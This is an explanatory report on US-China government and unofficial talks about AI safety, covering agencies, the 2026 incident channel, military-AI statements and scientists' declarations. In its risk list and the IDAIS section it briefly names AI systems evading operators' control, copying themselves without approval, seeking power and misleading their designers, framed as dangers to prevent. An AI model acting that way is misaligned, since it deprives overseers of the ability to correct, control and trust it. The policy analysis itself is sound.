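# US-China cooperation on AI safety and the differences in data, transparency and automated-decision rules

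## What would the two governments be agreeing about, and who speaks for each?

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 their governments have tried several times to talk about the dangers. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Much of this diplomacy concerns AI safety, which means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Officials worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies rather than governments build nearly all of these models.

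The two sides announced the dialogue under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use that term for AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and does not mention super intelligence. The different names do little harm. The larger problems are that officials in the two capitals mean different things by "safety" and that neither delegation controls everyone whose cooperation a serious agreement would need.

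### Risks that reach both countries

Some harms could reach both countries whichever of them built the model:

- AI-enabled cyberattack: a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software faster than defenders can repair them, which lets criminals or hostile states break into banks, power grids or telephone networks.
- Help with biological weapons: a model gives people without specialist training the knowledge they need to make a dangerous pathogen.
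- Loss of human control: an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not intend, and evades their attempts to stop it.
- Military accident: an AI system that steers a weapon or advises a commander makes an error that starts or widens a fight nobody chose.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a set of specialist comments from May 2026, two of the contributors trace the recent official interest to Anthropic's Mythos. The American company released the model, which has formidable hacking ability, only to a limited group. Paul Triolo thinks Mythos sharpened concern in both capitals about cyberattack, biosecurity and loss of control. Lizzi Lee says Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out, but later began to fear that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from Chinese users and leave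 China's telecom networks and logistics exposed. That fear gives China a self-interested reason to talk, which is probably more reliable than goodwill.

The two governments also trust each other least on cyberattacks, since each spies on the other's networks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 study of the agencies on both sides, suggests that the risk of AI helping people develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be an easier place to start. Neither government wants that knowledge to spread to third parties. On military accidents, the two presidents had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

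### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and it can also cover political and social stability, so translators must choose how to render it. The law firm HSF Kramer translates the title of China's main official catalogue of AI risks (人工智能安全治理框架) as "Framework for AI Safety Governance". Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, uses both words in "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

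Chinese regulators use the term "content security" (内容安全, *neirong anquan*) for the political risks of AI, meaning the chance that a chatbot or recommendation algorithm will produce or spread material that upsets the state's controls on online content. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years, this was the main concern of the regulator that tests Chinese models. A chatbot that gives a frank account of a forbidden political subject fails on content security, though an American tester looking for dangerous capabilities would see nothing wrong with it.

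A Chinese official who offers to discuss AI *anquan* may mean anything from engineered viruses to online dissent. But the overlap with American concerns has grown. Over roughly two years, Chinese regulators have extended their attention to cyberattack, psychological harm and the practical risks of AI agents, and the 2025 edition of the risk catalogue discusses loss of human control at some length. American officials have meanwhile narrowed their focus. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing frontier models, which the Asia Society notes deals mainly with cyber capabilities and leaves out misinformation, bias and wider social harm. A joint text about "AI safety" could therefore satisfy both delegations while committing them to different things, unless the drafters name each risk.

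### Who makes the rules in China

The Communist Party holds political power in China and directs the state through its own commissions and through party committees inside government bodies. Its top body is the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders around Xi Jinping. One member, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff and chairs the party's cyberspace commission. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the large development plans, such as the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy. But Sheehan finds that almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries and agencies below these two levels.

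The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, matters most among these. It has taken the lead on binding rules for algorithms and generative AI, and it makes companies register and test models before release. It also serves as the working office of Cai's commission, which gives it quick access to the top leadership. Its domestic focus is a weakness in negotiations, and Sheehan knows of little experience at the CAC in dealing with foreign officials on technical questions.

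TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC and writes the technical standards behind its rules. TC260 and CNCERT, the body that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, published the risk catalogue in September 2024 and a second version a year later. A new TC260 working group is now turning that catalogue into standards. The people at TC260 decide how Chinese companies test their models, so American testers who wanted to compare methods would need to meet them.

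The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has the most promising name but is a poorer match. It appeared in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese experts in 2024 that China would need its own institute to be considered for a new international network of government AI safety institutes. He says ministries competed over who would own it, and the government settled on an association of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association does not test models, although several members do, and it is not formally part of the government. A further problem is that the Beijing academy has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2025.

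Two other bodies come up whenever officials discuss who should lead a Chinese delegation. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT appeared, though the leadership never announced this role and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad on AI, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs, but the ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct other ministries.

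### Who makes the rules in the United States

An American president can direct federal agencies but few others, as Trump's order renaming AI illustrates. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the president had signed an order in late September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers only the executive branch and its non-statutory documents, and that it defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and a Democratic congressman predicted that Congress would too. Even some federal departments now use both terms on the same page.

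In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have seats on it.

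Treasury Secretary Bessent handles the talks with China for the United States. The Treasury has little history in AI policy and few staff working on it, but Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and AI was added to those talks. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that the two met on both subjects in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI session under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This arrangement gives AI negotiators with real access to their leaders, but it also means either side could trade away safety in bargaining over tariffs.

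The American government's largest pool of expertise in testing models is in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name. The name has changed again since the renaming order. NIST now calls the center CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was using those initials by 28 October. Most writing about the center uses the older name, CAISI.

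OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, though it cannot stop a company from releasing anything. CAISI also tests Chinese models, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that it found the Chinese model DeepSeek behind on accuracy, security and cost. Such findings make CAISI an awkward choice to represent the US in talks with China. Its position at home is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

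Outside the executive branch, Congress, the states and the courts shape US rules on AI, but none of them sends anyone to meetings with Chinese officials. Congress writes statutes and controls spending, but it has passed no general AI law. States have partly filled that gap with their own laws. Courts decide whether agencies and states have exceeded their authority, and what companies owe the people they harm.

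### Two ways of making law, and what each delegation can promise

China has no single AI law either. Scholars have drafted versions, but these have no legal effect. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the CAC and other authorities instead issue binding administrative measures on one technology at a time, and they can move fast. The tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the CAC and four co-issuing authorities adopted rules for human-like AI companions on 10 April 2026 and that the rules took effect on 15 July. The industry ministry, not the CAC, led the April rules on ethics review, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* lists nine other agencies alongside it. Still, a Chinese developer usually faces a national rule with a set effective date.

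American developers are subject to a mix of older sector-specific laws, state laws, the threat of lawsuits and their own promises. In 2026, when officials wanted to restrict foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, they turned to export-control regulations. The main federal framework for testing frontier models invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they may decline. The administration finalized this framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Company leaders have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which the Associated Press described as effectively industry self-policing.

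Suppose both delegations wanted every frontier developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. If Xi and Cai agreed, the CAC could turn that into a binding rule within months. Bessent could offer to share test methods or send CAISI staff to meet Chinese testers, because the executive branch can do those things alone. But he could not commit every American company to running the tests without the companies' consent or an act of Congress. China's commerce and foreign ministries cannot commit the army or the security services, so a promise about military AI would have to come from much higher up.

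The Asia Society study describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both systems, in which officials with power cannot evaluate frontier models and the people who understand the models lack power. It attributes the failure of the first official channel to this gap. That channel opened in Geneva in 2024, was staffed by generalist diplomats, and ended after the change of American president. One failed channel is weak evidence, and a new administration might well have dropped it whoever took part. Even so, an incident line is of little use if the official who answers it cannot tell a serious warning from a trivial one and does not know whom to alert.

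### Who is in the room, and what the text binds

In official talks, or Track 1, representatives speak for their governments. In unofficial talks, or Track 2, scholars, former officials and company staff meet but cannot commit anyone to anything. They can speak more frankly than government representatives and often know more. For example, several leading figures in CnAISDA have signed joint statements on AI dangers with Western scientists, but they have no mandate to negotiate.

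Some meetings fall between government diplomacy and unofficial talks. At a political dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026, the head of the Communist Party's international department met representatives of American political parties and business, along with strategic specialists. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports calls for cooperation from both sides. The Americans whom Xinhua lists did not attend as representatives of their government.

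International agreements differ in legal force. A treaty binds a country in international law, and an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. A president can also make binding executive agreements without that vote, within the powers the office already has. A political statement creates no legal duty. Governments keep to it because they would lose something by breaking it, such as trust or the other side's compliance, and a later government can drop it without breaking the law.

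The two governments' September 2026 announcement reads like a political commitment. Each described it in its own words, and Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the new alert channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the next round in November, Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and creating the channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An American delegation can deliver both without Congress. Sheehan, who favours the dialogue, expects little more than light coordination for now. On this view, the lack of a treaty matters less than it seems to, because each government will regulate its own companies for its own reasons, and talks can help by spreading warnings and good testing practice.

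## What have official US-China talks on AI produced?

Two and a half years of official talks have produced very little in writing. By early December 2026, the results were a sentence about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue that may not have held its November round, and an agreement to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. No published text obliges either government to test, restrict or disclose anything. Most of these results date from September 2026, so it is too early to call the effort a failure. American officials have described some of them more generously than the published texts support.

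### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists who came. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. China's delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency (the NDRC), the internet regulator (the CAC) and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

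At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially export controls on chips. The two governments published separate, polite accounts of the meeting, but issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Geopolitechs thinks the meeting was more about establishing a dialogue than producing concrete results.

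Commentators disagree about why the talks produced so little. The Asia Society study blamed generalist diplomats. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That seems a little too simple, because the White House's list of participants includes China's internet regulator and industry ministry. Both their account and the list could be right, since, according to Geopolitechs, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania ran the Chinese side, with the technical agencies in support.

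Geopolitechs also argues that China treated AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, sending more engineers would not have been enough to save the Geneva channel. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place.

In the one clear statement of the Biden years, Biden and Xi affirmed at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

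The statement probably changed little in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already thought the policy was wise for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not conventional weapons or AI systems that detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. It also includes no way to verify compliance. Still, it gave both militaries a public position that a later leader would find embarrassing to abandon, and it required them to give up almost nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for whatever the newer talks produce.

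After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the official AI safety channel lapsed. His administration showed little interest in reviving it, and for more than a year the two governments mostly argued about chips and computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026

Some people in China's policy world wanted the official talks back before the governments did. According to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the talks to resume. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, listed AI safety and climate change as challenges the two countries shared. By then, Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in both capitals.

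Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Beijing summit. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. The American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", then said "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

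The two governments described rather different aims. Guo talked about promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving the common welfare of the international community, while Bessent talked about keeping dangerous tools away from third parties. A dialogue could cover both, but the May announcement did not include a date, an agenda or the name of anyone who would lead it.

Over the summer, American commentators disagreed about the purpose of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo wanted the governments to define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas were too ambitious. They proposed regular contact between technical specialists, who would share what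 they knew about testing models and reducing risks but would not negotiate. They also reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee.

### New York, September 2026

China sent Vice Premier He Lifeng instead. He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on Sunday 20 September for an eighth round of trade consultations, with AI on the agenda. Bessent told journalists afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). Bessent compared AI to any other cross-border activity and said the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

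The Chinese side was much vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says little beyond its headline. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the alert system, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

China's Commerce Ministry gave its own account on 24 September, which the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, carried in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI"). It said that Bessent and He, the lead officials for their countries, had held a first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". "First" probably means the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

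### The state visit and its two texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House later that day, Xi spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reads this as some openness to setting boundaries. Xi proposed no particular boundary, so the two men may have been closer than their words suggest, but it is hard to read his remark as a wish to leave everything as it was.

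The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
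| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials very likely negotiated a common text, and each government then used its own term for the technology. Both also refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the governments counted the New York meeting as the first.

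The White House claimed that Beijing had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but the matching Chinese passage contains no such agreement. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the new term and attached importance to Trump's adoption of it, which is courteous but doesn't promise that China will use it. The discrepancy is trivial when it concerns a name, but it would be more serious if it concerned a military commitment.

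Neither passage contains the word "safety". The Chinese summary in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on the news site Caixin (财新网), likewise uses the words for risks, benefits and incidents and avoids the ambiguous *anquan*. The omission was sensible if deliberate, but it shifts the difficulty to the word "incident". An American official would probably take that to mean a model that helped break into a power grid or escaped its operators' control, while a Chinese official might also include a chatbot that spread forbidden political material.

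Public statements have not settled which incidents the channel would cover. Bessent first described it as a way to report incidents that could affect national security. By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he was saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. An attack by criminals using somebody else's model would fit the first description but might not fit the second. EconoTimes also found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

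The presidents also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work could overlap with the AI safety channel, so officials would need to know in advance which line to use if, for example, an AI-guided drone fired on a ship. The same report says the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

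Trump accepted an incident channel in the same week as he rejected guardrails. These decisions are consistent, because a channel for warnings doesn't slow down any company or forbid any model. It is about the least demanding form of cooperation available, which helps explain why the governments could agree on it within a week.

### Why a treasury secretary and a vice premier?

The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva. He Lifeng's economic team took over in 2026, and the Commerce Ministry has said that the follow-up will also go through the trade consultations. The September passages on the AI Dialogue do not mention trade, so it is unclear from them whether the dialogue is a separate body or an item on the trade agenda.

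The simplest explanation for the change is protocol, since Trump gave the AI talks to Bessent and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart. China may also still see AI talks much as it did in Geneva, as a way to support the broader relationship, and trade is now the most active part of that relationship. The published record does not show which mattered more.

One advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks is that the subject will keep coming up. The trade teams had reached their eighth round by September and both presidents want something from the talks, whereas the Geneva channel met once and lapsed. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the agreement to continue the dialogue was significant in itself, and that other countries might copy the notification mechanism.

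The AI talks are vulnerable because they now depend on how the trade talks go, and Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who would have to keep the AI Dialogue going will also be fighting over tariffs. Chip controls also complicate the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want them kept well away from talks on AI risk, and Bessent left them out of the September proposal. But China has complained about them since Geneva, and He Lifeng would naturally be the one to raise them, so keeping them out depends on both negotiators' restraint.

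Public accounts of the New York meeting name a treasury secretary, a trade representative and a vice premier, but no one who tests models. Finance and trade officials can agree that a hotline should exist, but comparing testing methods will require a working group, which neither government has yet announced.

### What Bessent expected from November

On 10 November, a week before the leaders met again, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose. Speaking at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. He also hoped to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and warned the audience to "harbor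 no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

The exchange of testing practices is the most useful item anyone has put forward in these talks, and it goes well beyond the September texts, which promise only an exchange of views. But it was one side's expectation, set out in a prepared speech. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same dinner. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix covered both speeches in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), and reported in the headline that the US would make super intelligence a focus of its consultations in Shenzhen. In Phoenix's summary, Xie calls for broader cooperation in trade, technology and culture but does not mention testing models.

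More than six weeks after the state visit, Bessent said only that the two sides had "agreed to establish" the incident channel, which suggests they had not yet set it up.

### Shenzhen, and two American accounts

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the annual APEC summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as warm but awkwardly timed, because Washington had tightened its limits on AI chips three days earlier. The opening remarks Ng reports covered the general relationship, trade, farm goods and Iran. Information about the AI discussion comes from two Americans who gave television interviews afterwards.

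BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, but the remarks it quotes from Trump's NBC News interview are weaker. Trump said the two men thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters, presents his remarks similarly. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions.

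That interview is the primary source for the phrase, and no joint document containing it has turned up, so it is best read as a report of a shared mood. Trump's own position had also shifted. In May he wanted "some guardrails", in September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and in November he approved of a minimum. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

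Bessent made the larger claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, covers an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. In it Bessent called the understanding on military decisions one of the major achievements of the trip, and put it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes;
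- the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target, or a missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react. The other two would cover only major operations, which might exclude both of those cases, and someone would have to decide what counts as major. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved but has little control over what happens. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was firmer on this point because it referred to human control.

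No Chinese text confirming Bessent's account has turned up, though Beijing may have published one and may well agree with the idea. Xi's remark in September about human control concerned AI development in general and did not mention military decisions. The White House had also announced more about the agreement on "super intelligence" than China's text contained. Until a Chinese official repeats the military understanding in public, it is safest to treat it as an American description of a private conversation. Nobody could hold China to it, and it would be hard to hold the United States to it because Bessent has given three versions.

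### Did the November round meet, and what happens in Miami?

There is no report that the AI Dialogue round due in November took place, and no published result. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the photo caption on Abiri's Caixin article said the next dialogue was set for November. The caption restates the September agreement, so it is weak evidence that the round had not yet happened. The two governments could also have met quietly in the last days of the month.

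They could also count the Shenzhen meeting as the round. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. In that case, the dialogue's second exchange was a discussion of less than an hour between the two presidents, and the promised comparison of testing practices either did not happen or was not made public.

Both governments have also agreed to the incident channel, but neither has said that it is working. Their silence does not prove that it is idle, since a line that carries secret warnings might never get much publicity. But governments usually want potential callers to know that a hotline exists and who answers it, and as of 17 November there was still no public record of who would answer this one.

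Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. The agenda Reuters describes covers tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods from each side and what to do about the trade truce that ends in January, but not AI. The summit would still be an easy place to announce who staffs the channel, or to set a new date for the dialogue if the November round were postponed.

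## What have unofficial and multilateral forums added?

Scholars, former officials and scientists from the United States and China had been discussing AI for years before their governments set up the AI Dialogue. They have compared terminology, simulated accidental wars and drafted rules for dangerous models. Their work probably contributed to one official step, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The big multilateral forums have produced many texts, several of them backed by both governments, but none requires either government to test or restrict a model.

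### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

One of the earlier unofficial channels, as China-US Focus notes, links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Brookings proposed the idea in July 2019 to Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the two teams first met that October. They discuss AI in national security, mostly weapons and military decisions. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. Two foundations pay for the talks, which are held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' April 2024 article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

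Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event where participants in the dialogue explained their methods. They published nothing for the first few years, which eased some of the pressure on them. Early on, each team also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these had more effect than almost anything else. If each country believes the other doesn't understand how unreliable military AI can be, it will expect its rival to rush unsafe systems into service and will be tempted to skip its own safeguards to keep up. A memo from the other side describing the same failures removes one excuse for rushing.

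The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident that could start a war. She left out whose system it was so that neither team could blame the other. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each feared most.

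The American and Chinese participants also found that they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. They compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published, without trying to agree on a single definition of each term. The first six entries included "lethality", "unmanned systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". Dong Ting of the Chinese team says that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to understand why the two countries see it differently. An entry for "incident" would be useful now that the governments have promised to warn each other about incidents.

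By April 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also agreed that humans should oversee such weapons and must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Delegates from both sides have also written on military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

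Participants are fairly frank about the dialogue's limits. Schneider told the 2025 audience that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military, and that the Americans had public policies on military AI to discuss while China had yet to publish its own. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that political tension had limited their progress and that new sanctions made the talks harder. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. He sees it as a place to try out ideas that governments can adopt or drop while keeping "total deniability".

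Nearly five years of unofficial talks did not give the US and China shared expectations of the agenda for their official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Weeks before the meeting, Brookings had published a list of subjects for it, including cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids and the use of AI to help make pathogens. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, has since called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas.

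### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists rather than security specialists. Four professors started them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in or near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Each produced a joint statement.

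The first was fairly general, though Russell's own comment on it was not. If developers cannot show that their approach is safe, he said in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Beijing meeting in March 2024 made the most concrete proposal. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that no AI system should:

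- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

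The signatories also proposed ways to enforce these lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their models would not cross a line, and a country's access to world markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither the US nor China has adopted the market rule or the spending target.

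Later statements were narrower. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also requests incident reporting. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on systems that deceive their developers and called for mandatory safety testing before and after release.

The full text of the April 2026 London statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title concerns preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to write these into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises.

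They were especially worried about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change the model. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so they asked developers to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge from its training data. They also asked for compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

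The Beijing red lines have more support in Chinese industry than in American industry. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research among the signatories. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An executive's signature doesn't bind a company, and no institution exists to decide whether a model has crossed a red line.

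### Summits, resolutions and standards that involve both governments

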